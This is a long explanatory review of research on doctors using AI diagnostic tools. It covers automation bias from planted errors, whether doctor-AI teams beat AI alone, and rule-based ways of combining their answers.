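Doctors who trust an AI's advice will sometimes accept its errors too. Ihsan Ayyub Qazi's group tested this directly in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. The trained doctors in the group's earlier study in Pakistan had come within 11.5 points of the AI. Between June and August 2025, 44 doctors with similar training diagnosed six vignettes in 75 minutes. All of them could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations and ordinary references. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six vignettes.

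Doctors given sound recommendations scored 84.9% on average, and those given the flawed set scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Their first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with sound recommendations and 76.1% with the flawed set. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of participants in both groups consulted the chatbot.

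Only half the vignettes contained errors, so the errors must have lowered accuracy in those vignettes by more than the overall average. If the two groups did equally well on the three sound vignettes, the doctors still chose the right diagnosis in about 62% of the vignettes with planted errors.

Because the trial had no group without ChatGPT, the 14-point difference combines the harm of being misled with the loss of help. In the vignettes with errors, one group of doctors received wrong advice while the other received correct advice. In an earlier trial by the same research group, doctors using only ordinary references scored 42.6%. Scores from separate trials are not strictly comparable, but doctors whose advice included errors may still have done better than they would have with no advice.

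An American study by Jabbour and colleagues did compare clinicians with their own unaided performance. It surveyed hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 states in 2022 and 2023. According to The Hospitalist, each clinician saw nine vignettes of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see the AI's predictions with explanations and 231 to see the predictions alone.

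In Patient Safety Learning's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023), clinicians' accuracy rose by 4.4 points when they saw a standard model's predictions with explanations and fell by 11.3 points when they saw predictions from a deliberately biased model. On these figures, the harm would cancel the benefit if a model gave biased predictions for about 28% of patients and standard ones for the rest.

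The explanations did not clearly reduce the harm from the biased model, though they should have exposed it. University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that the explanations highlighted irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80. Clinicians may not recognise what an explanation reveals about the model, or may look only at the prediction.

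### Does experience protect doctors?

*Automation Bias in Mammography*, a 2023 paper by Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, compared radiologists at three levels of experience who read mammograms with an AI's suggested grade of suspicion. According to *Augmentation or erosion*, the inexperienced radiologists graded 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the AI's suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Accuracy fell from 81.3% to 24.8% for the moderately experienced and from 82.3% to 45.5% for the very experienced.

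Experience clearly helped, but even the most experienced radiologists misread more than half of the mammograms that came with wrong suggestions. As in the Pakistani trial, the figures compare performance with correct advice to performance with wrong advice, so the drop includes the lost benefit of correct advice as well as the harm from wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion* also treats simulated readings as a source of hypotheses, because they do not establish how often such errors happen in a clinic.

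A later mammography study tracked where radiologists looked. Their median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39% when the AI wrongly suggested that there was no cancer, as AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports. They were also less likely to fix their eyes on the cancer, and looked at it for less time. Some of them evidently had not looked closely enough to form an opinion of their own to weigh against the AI's suggestion. The resistance rate would miss part of this harm, because it assumes that the radiologist had already reached an answer unaided.

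False alarms had a different effect in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, where they mainly misled less experienced readers. Nine readers looked at 20 brain scans with and without an AI that marked possible aneurysms, sometimes wrongly. Inexperienced readers called the scans with false marks unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI and only 7 of 30 with it. For moderately experienced readers the count fell from 18 to 14, and for very experienced readers it stayed at 19. Thirty readings per group is a small sample, but the pattern is plausible. An expert can inspect a marked blood vessel and see that it is normal, but a radiologist has nothing in particular to inspect when the AI fails to mark a cancer.

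### Bias or bad information

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu have argued in response to this research that "automation bias" may be the wrong name for the effect of bad information. A doctor who follows wrong advice makes an error, but may still have given the advice the weight it deserved.

In the earlier example, a doctor who was 60% sure of a diagnosis had good reason to switch when a machine with 80% accuracy gave a different one. If a researcher had secretly replaced the machine's answer with a wrong one, the doctor would have been wrong to switch, but not biased. Over many unaltered cases, switching to the machine's answer in this situation would raise the doctor's accuracy.

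The doctors in the Pakistani trial had learned to use a chatbot that was usually right on such cases, and they could not have known that half of its recommendations now contained planted errors. To establish bias, researchers would have to show that the doctors trusted ChatGPT more than its record justified, or that they followed it more readily than they would have followed the same mistake in a textbook. Comparing sound and flawed recommendations cannot show either. The practical warning still holds, because a wrong diagnosis is just as bad for the patient when the doctor reasoned well. But training doctors to be less trusting would make sense only if they were biased. If the problem is bad information, the remedy is a more accurate chatbot or a signal that a particular answer is unreliable.

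A doctor who keeps following an AI after seeing that it is wrong would be showing an obvious sign of bias. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, looked for this in two experiments with 223 physicians. The physicians treated 60 imaginary patients with an invented disease, one after another. An AI had labelled half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as having low sensitivity, but the labels were meaningless. For each patient, the physician decided whether to give the drug and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered.

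In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, whether or not they were labelled highly sensitive. The physicians gave the drug to 89% of patients with that label and 56% of the others. Afterwards, they rated its effectiveness on a scale from 0 to 100, averaging 69.5 for the patients labelled highly sensitive and 51 for the others. The correct rating was 50 for both groups, the difference between the two recovery rates.

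In the second experiment, 70% of patients recovered with or without the drug, so the correct effectiveness rating was zero. The 118 physicians gave the drug to 78% of the patients labelled highly sensitive and 37% of the others, and rated its effectiveness at 67.6 for the first group and 47.2 for the second. Physicians who treated more patients also tended to rate the drug more highly.

This pattern suggests how a wrong label can go uncorrected. The physicians in the first experiment treated about 27 of the 30 patients labelled highly sensitive, leaving only about three untreated for comparison. They saw many recoveries after treatment but had almost no chance to see what happened without it. In the second experiment, six or seven such patients went untreated. A clinician who follows a machine's advice nearly every time will likewise rarely find out what would have happened if they hadn't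 followed it.

The evidence for bias is inconclusive. Vinas and colleagues concede that the physicians may have deferred sensibly, because they knew nothing about the disease and nobody had told them whether the AI was experimental or validated. Doctors also learn to follow established classifications unless they have a strong reason not to. People tend to overrate useless treatments when most patients recover anyway, so the labels explain the difference between the two ratings better than why the physicians thought the worthless drug worked at all.

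### Why more trust is no cure

More trust in the AI leads doctors to accept more of its correct advice but also more of its wrong advice, unless they can tell which advice is correct. The citations in the dermatology study illustrate this problem. Chanda and colleagues grouped the disagreements by whether the physician thought at least one cited passage supported CORA's answer.

| | At least one supportive citation | No supportive citation |
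|---|---|---|
| Correct advice accepted | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| Wrong advice resisted | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |
| Right at the end | 101 of 144 | 40 of 75 |
| Right if always siding with the machine | 121 of 144 | 50 of 75 |

When physicians found a supportive citation, they accepted more than twice as much correct advice as when they found none, but they also gave up 15 of the 23 right answers that CORA contradicted. When they found no supportive citation, they rejected almost all the wrong advice, but also two-thirds of the correct advice.

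Citations gave some indication of whether CORA was right. On questions that three physicians had rated, CORA was right 92.9% of the time when most of them found a supportive citation and 65.8% when they did not. The physicians seem to have given this difference too much weight. Even in disagreements without a supportive citation, CORA was right 50 times and the physician 25. Physicians therefore had reason to trust CORA less when it lacked a supportive citation, but usually not to prefer their own answer.

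A passage can also seem to support an answer because it discusses the right disease or drug, even when it doesn't establish that the answer is correct. Chanda and colleagues suggest that software should indicate whether a source proves the answer or only matches its subject, and warn the doctor when the search has found only weak evidence.

The study does not prove that the citations changed the physicians' minds. It did not randomly assign good and bad citations, and the physicians rated them after seeing CORA's answer. Physicians already persuaded by an answer might have rated its citations more generously, despite the instruction to judge the two separately. The figures for resistance also come from only 48 decisions, and the confidence interval for the 34.8% runs from 17% to 53%. To separate cause from effect, the researchers propose pairing right and wrong answers with passages that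 support them, contradict them or merely share their topic.

If the physicians had treated every disagreement as they treated those with a supportive citation, they would have accepted about 131 of the 171 pieces of correct advice instead of 110. They would also have given up about 31 of the 48 right answers that the AI contradicted, instead of 17. The net gain would have been about seven right answers, or one percentage point. With complete trust, they would have accepted all 171 and given up all 48, matching the AI's 87.5% accuracy without correcting any of its errors.

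## How general the shortfall is and whether the comparison is fair

People deciding with an AI's help also do worse than the AI alone in fields far from medicine. Vaccaro and colleagues drew 370 results from their 106 experiments and expressed each as Hedges' *g*, which is roughly the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation. On average, teams scored 0.23 standard deviations below the better of the human alone and the AI alone (confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39), and 0.64 above the human alone (0.53 to 0.74).

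The second figure is probably too high, because Vaccaro's team found signs that experiments in which the AI helped people were more likely to be published. They found no such signs for the comparison with the better of the human and the AI working alone. The first figure may slightly understate how well teams do by that comparison. When the human and the AI are about equally good, whichever scores higher may have done so partly by luck, which sets the bar for the team too high. This matters little when one of them is far better than the other.

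### Who the better partner is

The average of −0.23 combines two opposite results. In experiments where the human alone beat the AI alone, the team outperformed the human by 0.46 standard deviations. Where the AI alone was better, the team did 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI, although people also gained the most from the AI's help in these experiments.

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust themselves. They illustrate this with a study that kept the interface and the kind of participants the same across different tasks and used an AI that was 73% accurate on each. People spotting fake hotel reviews scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, still below the AI's own score. People classifying images of birds scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI.

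These scores imply that people were much better at settling disagreements with the AI on the birds than on the hotel reviews. If people's errors were unrelated to the AI's, exactly one of the two would be right on about 48 of every 100 hotel reviews. To reach 69% accuracy overall, people must have picked the right answer in about 60% of those 48, while always siding with the AI would have been right in 69% of them. On the same assumption, exactly one would be right on about 36 of every 100 bird images, and people must have picked the right answer in about 86% of those, while always keeping their own answer would have been right in only 61%. The bird classifiers' result therefore reflects much more than a higher starting score, though one pair of tasks cannot establish a general rule.

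If the rule holds in medicine, doctors working with AI should do worse than the AI alone mainly on tasks where the AI is better at diagnosis than they are, and it is not better on most tasks. Chen, Alyakin and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-assisted systematic review of large language models in clinical medicine*, found 1,046 direct comparisons between language models and humans in studies published from January 2022 to September 2025. The models did better in 33% of them. That figure depended strongly on how realistic the task was and how much training the humans had, and many of the models are now out of date. Still, it shows that the trials in which AI beat doctors are part of a much more mixed record.

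The experiments Vaccaro pooled are only a loose guide to medicine, because some involved doctors and others involved crowdworkers or students. The search for studies also ended in June 2023, before any of the language-model trials described above had appeared. Results varied widely, and almost 98% of that variation reflects real differences between experiments rather than sampling error, so the average is a poor predictor of how any particular team will do. But the shortfall did not clearly differ by type of participant, which is some reason to expect it among doctors too.

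The type of task mattered. When people chose from a fixed set of options, teams fell 0.27 below the better partner. When people created something open-ended, such as a text or an image, teams were 0.19 ahead, but that could be due to chance (−0.09 to 0.48). Reading an X-ray is a choice among options, while writing a plan for a patient is closer to creation. The GPT-4 trial on patient management is also the one in which doctors came closest to closing a large gap, though that may be a coincidence.

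### What the medical syntheses compare

Most syntheses of medical studies cannot show whether doctors using AI do worse than the AI alone, because they compare these doctors only with unaided doctors. *The Effect of LLM Assistance on Diagnostic Accuracy* (Tretow, Schwebel and colleagues, 2025) pooled 15 studies in which 498 physicians made 7,274 case evaluations. Language models improved accuracy by 0.20 standard deviations (confidence interval 0.12 to 0.29), enough to lift a physician from the middle of the unaided group to about the 58th percentile. This is fairly good evidence of a small average benefit, but the benefit varied substantially between studies, and the synthesis could not identify the conditions that produce it.

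Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, set stricter entry rules. Ten studies qualified, and only two of them could be pooled on diagnostic accuracy. Doctors using a language model were 1.59 times as likely to be right, but the confidence interval, 0.08 to 32.74, was too wide to show whether the model helped. Two studies that scored doctors on marking schemes gave a clearer gain of 4.9 points (0.7 to 9.1). Averaging the two American GPT-4 trials, with more weight on the more precise one, gives about 5 points, so pooling adds little to what those trials had already shown. Wang's team also estimated that a new study of the same kind might find an effect anywhere from −32 to 41 points.

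A third synthesis covers older kinds of AI, mostly software that reads chest X-rays. *Impact of AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems on Diagnostic Accuracy* (2026) pooled five randomised trials and found a gain of 0.18 standard deviations over standard care (0.003 to 0.362). However, most of the 12,657 participants were patients, and the result is no longer statistically significant when one trial is left out.

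*Human-AI teaming in healthcare: 1 + 1 > 2?* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), an analysis of 52 clinical studies, is the broadest medical evidence on how teams compare with the machine alone. It found that AI can improve clinicians' performance but that the two together rarely achieve full complementarity, the equivalent of synergy. Junior clinicians gained more than senior ones. Clinicians also gained more when they saw the case and the AI's output together than when they committed to an answer first. Studies that require a first answer, like the one with dermatology questions, may therefore understate what doctors can do with the same machine. Wang and colleagues also report that, in the studies that included the machine alone, doctors using it did not always beat it.

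Both results agree with Vaccaro's, but weaknesses in the studies they summarise affect them too. Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Consilium*, caution that the syntheses from 2026 still have substantial risks of bias and selective publication. If medical journals favour studies in which AI helped, as Vaccaro's tests suggest for the wider literature, the true gains over unaided doctors may be even smaller than the small gains reported.

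### Newer machines

The trials may be outdated, since they tested systems from 2023 (GPT-4 and AMIE) and 2019 (the radiology classifier). Newer systems have a larger lead over doctors, but the two most prominent studies of them in 2026 did not test whether doctors can make use of that lead.

The first study, *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks of a physician* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2026), used records from 76 real emergency cases, randomly selected from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center. It compared o1, an OpenAI model that reasons at length before answering, with two experienced physicians. The model and each physician listed possible diagnoses from the text in the record at three moments: arrival, the emergency doctor's assessment, and admission to a ward or intensive care. Two other physicians graded the lists without knowing who or what had written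 them. The table shows how often a list included the exact diagnosis or one very close to it.

| | o1 | First physician | Second physician |
|---|---|---|---|
| On arrival | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| After the emergency doctor's assessment | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| At admission | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

The lead o1 held over the first physician fell from nine patients out of 76 on arrival to two at admission. In a separate test on 18 teaching cases, o1-preview, the predecessor of o1, was not clearly better than doctors at listing the diagnoses that are dangerous to miss.

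Brodeur's team did not test how doctors performed with o1. The paper's scores for doctors working with AI come from earlier GPT-4 trials. On the five management cases, o1-preview alone had a median score of 89%, compared with 41% for doctors using GPT-4. This 48-point gap is not a fair measure of the shortfall, because those doctors had a much weaker model, which scored 42% by itself.

The second study tested MAI-DxO, the Microsoft system that simulates a panel of clinicians. The system chooses questions about the patient's history, orders tests, and orders more if the results call for it, according to Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026). EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that it diagnosed 83% of 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, while physicians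 scored 36% with textbooks and online references and 22% without them. On a set of more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and physicians 47%.

The AI's lead depends heavily on what the doctors are allowed to use. In 2025, *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, an earlier paper on the system, reported 80% accuracy for the AI and 20% for general physicians, a fourfold difference. In the 2026 results, the AI is 2.3 times as accurate as physicians with references. The gap shrank mostly because giving physicians references made the comparison fairer.

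Microsoft compared the system with individual physicians, none of whom used it. Its planned hospital study with Beth Israel Deaconess will compare the system's assessments with physicians' independent ones, so as described it will not test a team either. Bokov and colleagues ranked even newer models, with GPT-5.6-Sol first, but also without doctors using them.

The old trials are therefore a poor guide to the size of the shortfall today. They give little reason to think it has disappeared, because doctors would have to accept a much larger share of the AI's correct advice just to keep the gap from growing. But nobody has published the scores of doctors using these two systems, and doctors may follow advice more often from a system with a better reputation.

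### Cases that arrive already written

In studies that use vignettes, the AI gets the findings without having to question or examine the patient. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026) compares such studies to licensing exams, which test one part of a doctor's work in isolation.

This is a good objection to the claim that a machine could replace a doctor. It explains less well why doctors using the machine score lower than the machine alone, since the vignette spares the doctors the same work.

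MAI-DxO also shows that a machine can do some of the selecting. Its test begins with a short case description, and the machine or physician has to request everything else. A program called the Gatekeeper, which has the full case, answers the requests. According to *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, it also makes up plausible results for tests that the original case did not mention, because refusing to answer would reveal which tests matter less. A machine that could only interpret information that other people had selected would do badly on this test.

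The Gatekeeper is easier to question than many real patients, though, because it interprets medical questions correctly and answers them accurately. Members of the public often left out important symptoms when they consulted a chatbot. A high score with the Gatekeeper therefore does not show that the AI could get the same facts from someone who is frightened or confused.

The emergency study offers another check on whether the AI depended on doctors to pick out the important facts. On arrival, the record held little more than the patient's complaint, vital signs and a nurse's note. By admission, it also held the emergency doctors' work. If the AI depended on doctors in this way, its lead should have grown as they added more important facts, but it shrank. This is not conclusive, because test results also make the diagnosis easier, which leaves less room for either the AI or the doctors to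 be ahead.

A text-only test is unfair to the team because doctors in a hospital also see and hear the patient. Brodeur and colleagues point out that their study left this out for both the doctors and the machine. Such a study can show that doctors add little to a machine when both read the same text, but not how much they would add at the bedside. The radiology experiment gives a partial answer, because the clinical history, which its machine lacked, helped the doctors only slightly.

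### Marks for thoroughness

Chatbots write long answers, and many marking schemes reward length. In *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks*, allenlimd reproduces a letter they wrote making this criticism of Brodeur's study. One of the study's management questions asks how to investigate unexplained weight loss. Its marking scheme offers 19 points across 22 items and deducts nothing for unnecessary tests. Ordering an abdominal CT scan earns one point, as does asking whether the patient can afford food.

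The letter also describes a patient who turned out to have Crohn's disease, an inflammation of the gut. o1-preview proposed more than 30 tests for this patient, including a bone marrow biopsy, and consultations with four kinds of specialist. The graders rated the plan "helpful", the middle of three grades, though a patient might not have found so much testing helpful.

Scoring schemes like these can penalize a doctor for using a chatbot well. If the chatbot suggests ten tests and the doctor orders only the three that the patient needs, the doctor has improved the plan but will score lower than the chatbot. Part of o1-preview's large lead on the management cases could have arisen this way.

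But the shortfall also appears where long answers earn no extra marks. Physicians answering dermatology questions only had to choose one option and still scored lower than the AI. AMIE still outperformed the doctors using it when the researchers shortened its lists to the length of theirs. The criticism therefore casts doubt on the size of the gap in trials with additive marking schemes, but much less on whether a gap exists.

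### Few cases and careful prompts

Brodeur and colleagues gave o1-preview the six vignettes from the first GPT-4 trial. Its median score was 97%, compared with 76% for doctors using GPT-4. After statistical adjustment, its lead was 18.6 points, but the confidence interval ran from −2.0 to 39.3. This was not enough to show that o1-preview was better than the doctors, because it had answered only six cases, once each.

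By that standard, the first GPT-4 trial is weak evidence on its own, and most of the evidence for a shortfall comes from the larger studies of AMIE, dermatology questions and chest X-rays.

Another weakness of the five comparisons in Brodeur's study that used written cases is that the doctors' scores came from earlier publications, so their graders may have been stricter or more generous than the AI's. In the emergency study, the same graders scored both the doctors and the AI, which avoided this problem.

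Published cases may also have been in the model's training data. On 143 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, o1-preview's list included the right diagnosis 79.8% of the time for cases published before its training data ended and 73.5% for later ones. The difference could easily be chance, but only about 34 of the cases were recent, too few to rule out a modest benefit from memorization. This is less of a concern for the emergency records, because private hospital records are unlikely to have been in the training data.

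Researchers gave GPT-4 a refined prompt that the doctors lacked. Whether this was unfair depends on what the score is meant to estimate. A hospital can install a good prompt once and use it for every patient, so the score is a reasonable estimate of what GPT-4 could contribute. However, it poorly reflects the answers that the doctors in the trial saw.

Newer models, at least, do not seem to need careful tuning to score high. *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024), the first version of the study, reports that o1-preview scored about twice as high as GPT-4 had on the management cases when given the prompt that Goh's team had used for GPT-4.

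### Experts who disagree

When a panel's opinion defines the correct answer, an AI can outscore physicians by agreeing with the panel more often than they do. In the radiology experiment, the AI's lead over most of the radiologists disappeared when other radiologists provided the answers counted as correct.

Random mistakes by a panel would not create a shortfall, however. They would hide one. Suppose the question has a yes-or-no answer and the panel is wrong in a share *e* of cases, for reasons unrelated to anyone else's errors. A reader who is really right with probability *a* will appear to be right with probability

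*a*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *a*)*e*

The apparent gap between any two readers is then their real gap multiplied by 1 − 2*e*, where *e* is the panel's error rate. If the panel is wrong 10% of the time, a machine that is 10 points better than the team will appear only 8 points better. The panel would produce a false shortfall only if it shared the machine's mistakes more often than the team's. This could happen, for example, if a panel and a machine read the same image without the patient's history while the doctors had it, but the Mount Sinai panel did have the history.

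The two graders in the emergency study gave the same grade to only 54% of the lists they both rated (Cohen's kappa 0.51). But when asked which lists came from a machine, one answered "can't tell" 84% of the time and the other 94%, so a bias for or against machines can hardly have influenced their grades.

Some of the other studies depend less on a panel. In the cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, doctors had eventually reached a diagnosis after further tests or surgery, and graders only had to decide whether an answer matched it. Doctors using AMIE also did worse than AMIE alone on these cases.

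### Accuracy and the patient's health

A correct diagnosis helps a patient only if it changes what happens next. Brodeur and colleagues acknowledge that the pressing decisions in an emergency department are often how urgently to see a patient, where to send them and what to do immediately. A doctor can get these right without yet knowing the disease. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, the surgeon Ewen Harrison says that a good list of possible diagnoses is not the same as better care. Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield adds that the study did not examine which patients the AI got wrong. An AI that is more accurate on average could still do worse for older patients or those who speak little English.

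A more accurate AI could make care worse. Each extra disease on a list of possible diagnoses can prompt another test, and tests cause false alarms, delays and sometimes injuries. None of the accuracy scores includes these harms, although the MAI-DxO researchers estimated the financial cost of the tests.

According to M3 Global Research, Rao and colleagues (2026) found that language models tend to settle on a diagnosis too early when several remain possible. The researchers concluded that the models are not ready to make clinical decisions without a doctor.

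All this is a strong reason not to use the trials to justify an AI acting alone. It does not show that patients do better when doctors have the final say, because the same evidence is missing for teams. Of the 4,609 studies that Chen, Alyakin and colleagues identified, 1,048 used data from real patients, and only 19 of these were prospective randomised trials. Outside a few areas such as mammography screening, researchers have rarely been able to check whether a doctor's changes to the AI's answer helped the patient.

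In Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026), David Reich, the chief clinical officer of Mount Sinai Health System, says o1 is quite accurate and the open question is how to introduce such a system into clinical workflows so that care improves. To answer that, researchers would have to follow patients after doctors had used the AI in ordinary work.

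## Ways of dividing the work between doctor and machine

In most of the trials described so far, doctors could use or ignore the machine's output as they liked. A hospital can instead have the doctor and the machine analyse each case separately before comparing their views, combine their answers by a fixed rule, or let the machine decide some cases alone. These designs take progressively more of the decision away from the doctor.

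### Separate opinions, then a comparison

In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the first GPT-4 trial, tried changing how doctors and GPT-4 exchange opinions. They gave GPT-4 standing instructions to analyse each case itself, then compare its view with the doctor's in a table of the diagnoses either had proposed and the main evidence for and against each. The doctor could then question GPT-4 further before submitting a final answer.

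Seventy American physicians, nearly all in internal medicine, took part in the winter of 2024–25. They had an hour for up to six vignettes, the same ones that Goh's team had used, and graders applied the same 19-mark scheme. The researchers tested two versions:

- **AI first:** 27 doctors pasted the case into GPT-4 and read its analysis before giving their own.
- **Doctor first:** 43 doctors answered with ordinary references, then pasted in the case together with their answers, read GPT-4's response and either revised their answers or kept them.

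| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Doctors with ordinary references | 75% |
| Doctor first, then GPT-4 | 82% |
| GPT-4 first, then doctor | 85% |
| GPT-4 alone | 87% |

In both versions, doctors using GPT-4 scored higher than doctors using ordinary references. The adjusted gain was 9.9 points when GPT-4 went first (confidence interval 4.7 to 15) and 6.8 points when the doctor did (4.0 to 9.6). GPT-4 alone still had the highest average, which the paper's abstract gives as 90%, but its lead over the doctors using it was not statistically significant. This does not show that they performed equally well, because the researchers scored only 30 of GPT-4's own answers, five per vignette.

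If GPT-4 scored 87%, the doctors closed about four-fifths of the gap with it when it went first and just over half when it went second. In the first GPT-4 trial, they closed about an eighth. Everett and colleagues credit the collaborative design, because doctors with ordinary references and GPT-4 alone scored about the same in both trials. But no group in the new trial used the ordinary chatbot. The doctors were also more familiar with chatbots (8% had never used one, compared with 32% in the earlier trial), and a facilitator showed them how to paste in the whole case. The design may well have helped, but we can't separate its effect from those of the other changes using this trial alone.

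The 75% baseline is the average score of the doctor-first group's initial answers, before they saw GPT-4's analysis. Some of that group's gain may therefore come from looking at the case twice. The AI-first group is compared with different people, who may have been slightly better or worse to begin with.

The two versions differed by 3 points in overall score, which could be due to chance. GPT-4 going first had a clearer advantage on the final diagnosis and next steps, the part of the answer that a doctor would act on, where the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher (1.1 to 16). The analysis by Liu and colleagues also favoured showing clinicians the AI's output from the start.

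Within the doctor-first group, scores on these actionable decisions rose in 52 cases after the doctor read GPT-4's analysis and fell in 12 (8%). Eleven of those 12 lost only one mark out of four. The exchange did much more good than harm, but some doctors replaced a better answer with a worse one. *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026), which compared using an AI during and after the doctor's own reasoning, also reports that physicians occasionally gave up a correct diagnosis for the AI's wrong one. The AI helped them most with diseases that affect fewer than one person in 100,000, where unaided doctors did worst.

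GPT-4's second opinion was not fully independent of the doctor's. GPT-4 was instructed to analyse the case before considering the doctor's answers, but in the doctor-first version it received both in the same message. Everett's team checked 29 cases from each version. GPT-4's supposedly independent list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses in 48% of cases when it had seen them, but when it had not, its list included all three of a doctor's diagnoses for the same vignette in only 3%.

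A doctor who reads such a list will take the agreement as confirmation, although GPT-4 may only be repeating the doctor's idea. An easy fix is to have the software send GPT-4 the case alone, save its answer, and only then send it the doctor's answer.

### Combining the answers by rule

Even after a well-organised exchange, the doctor has to decide how far to trust the machine. A rule can replace that decision by combining answers that the doctor and the machine give separately. This is mechanical prediction in Meehl's sense, with the doctor's opinion as one of the inputs.

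In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) tested what they call the hybrid confirmation tree, a simple rule for yes-or-no questions. If the person and the machine agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person, who has not seen the machine's answer, decides.

The researchers simulated this rule with more than 41,000 decisions from ten existing datasets. Four were medical, two on skin cancer and two on finding lesions during colonoscopy. The others covered tasks such as spotting deepfake videos and fake hotel reviews. In all ten, the rule was more accurate than giving people the machine's advice and letting them decide. The advantage ranged from 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points and averaged 4.45 (3.73 to 5.27).

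The table shows how each method settled disagreements, which arose in about a third of cases.

| Disagreement | Share of all cases | Right after taking advice | Right after a second person decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine right, first person wrong | 21% | 34% | 71% |
| Machine wrong, first person right | 13% | 80% | 47% |

People who received advice mostly kept their own answer, whether or not it was right. The second person had no answer of their own to defend, so they sided with the machine much more often when it was right. They also sided with it more often when it was wrong, but those cases were less common.

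These averages also allow a rough comparison with the machine alone. Out of 100 cases, about 34 produce a disagreement. People taking advice get 17 or 18 of those right, while the tie-breaking rule and always siding with the machine each get 21. On average, then, the rule recovers what people lose by rejecting good advice but does not clearly beat the machine. On individual tasks, the rule narrowed the gap where people taking advice had scored below the machine and increased their lead where they had scored above it.

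A little algebra shows when the rule should beat the machine. In effect it is a majority vote, so it overrules the machine only when two people independently give the opposite answer. Suppose each person is right with probability *p*, the machine is right with probability *a*, and their errors are unrelated. The two people should win the vote if their combined odds of being right are better than the machine's:

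(*p* / (1 − *p*))² > *a* / (1 − *a*)

Suppose two doctors overrule the machine whenever they agree on a yes-or-no question, and all three make errors independently. If each doctor is right 70% of the time, the odds that they are right when they agree are (7/3)², or about 5.4 to 1, roughly the same as for a machine with 84% accuracy. The rule would therefore score about 83% with an 80% accurate machine, which is better than the machine alone, but only about 87% with a 90% accurate one, which is worse. If each doctor is right 80% of the time, the rule would improve on machines with up to 94% accuracy.

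In practice, the machine and the second person tend to make errors on the same cases, so the rule is less effective than this calculation suggests. When the machine was wrong, the second person was right only 47% of the time, presumably because those cases tend to be hard for people too.

The rule also takes more staff time than giving one doctor advice, because it needed a second person in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the task. A breast-screening programme in which two radiologists already read every mammogram would save time by adopting it, while a clinic with one doctor per patient would need a second doctor. Berger and colleagues suggest reserving senior doctors for the disagreements. When the first person came from the least accurate third of participants and the second from the most accurate third, the rule was 17 points more accurate than giving the first person advice.

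Voting is harder when the question is open-ended, because two doctors may describe the same disease in different words. Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025), in *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, solved this problem with software that converts each diagnosis into a code from SNOMED CT, a standard medical vocabulary. Physicians on an online training platform had written 40,762 lists of diagnoses for 2,133 vignettes. The researchers gave the same vignettes to five language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus.

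Each diagnosis earns points from every list on which it appears:

score of a diagnosis = sum of (weight of the source ÷ rank on that source's list)

Each source's weight reflects its accuracy on a separate set of vignettes. The physicians all share one weight because many had diagnosed only a few cases. A source's first choice gets its full weight in points, and its second choice gets half. Suppose a doctor with a weight of 1 lists sarcoidosis first and tuberculosis second, while a model with a weight of 1.2 lists lymphoma first and sarcoidosis second. Sarcoidosis gets 1 + 0.6 = 1.6 points, lymphoma 1.2 and tuberculosis 0.5. The combined list puts sarcoidosis first, although the model, the more accurate source, ranked lymphoma first. The doctor never has to decide whether to trust the model.

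Combining one physician's list with one model's gave better results than either list alone. This held for all five models, even though four of them outperformed the average physician. The gain over the model alone was largest for the weakest model and smallest for the best.

The models left the right diagnosis off their lists of five in 34% to 54% of vignettes, and an individual physician had named it in 30% to 38% of those vignettes. Even at the low end of both ranges, a physician could supply a diagnosis that the model had missed in about 10% of all vignettes. A formula for combining their answers will capture only part of this potential gain, because it cannot determine which source is right.

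The formula works because a physician and a model that were both wrong seldom put the same wrong disease first, so a disease on both lists was more likely to be the right one. Two language models made the same mistake more often than a physician and a model did, but pooling models still helped. An earlier version of the study, *Human-AI collectives produce the most accurate differential diagnoses* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2024), found that Claude 3 Opus alone had the right disease among its first five in 65.0% of vignettes, compared with 71.8% for all five models together. Pooling models can therefore provide some of the benefit of a second opinion without a doctor, though adding a doctor also improved the pooled list.

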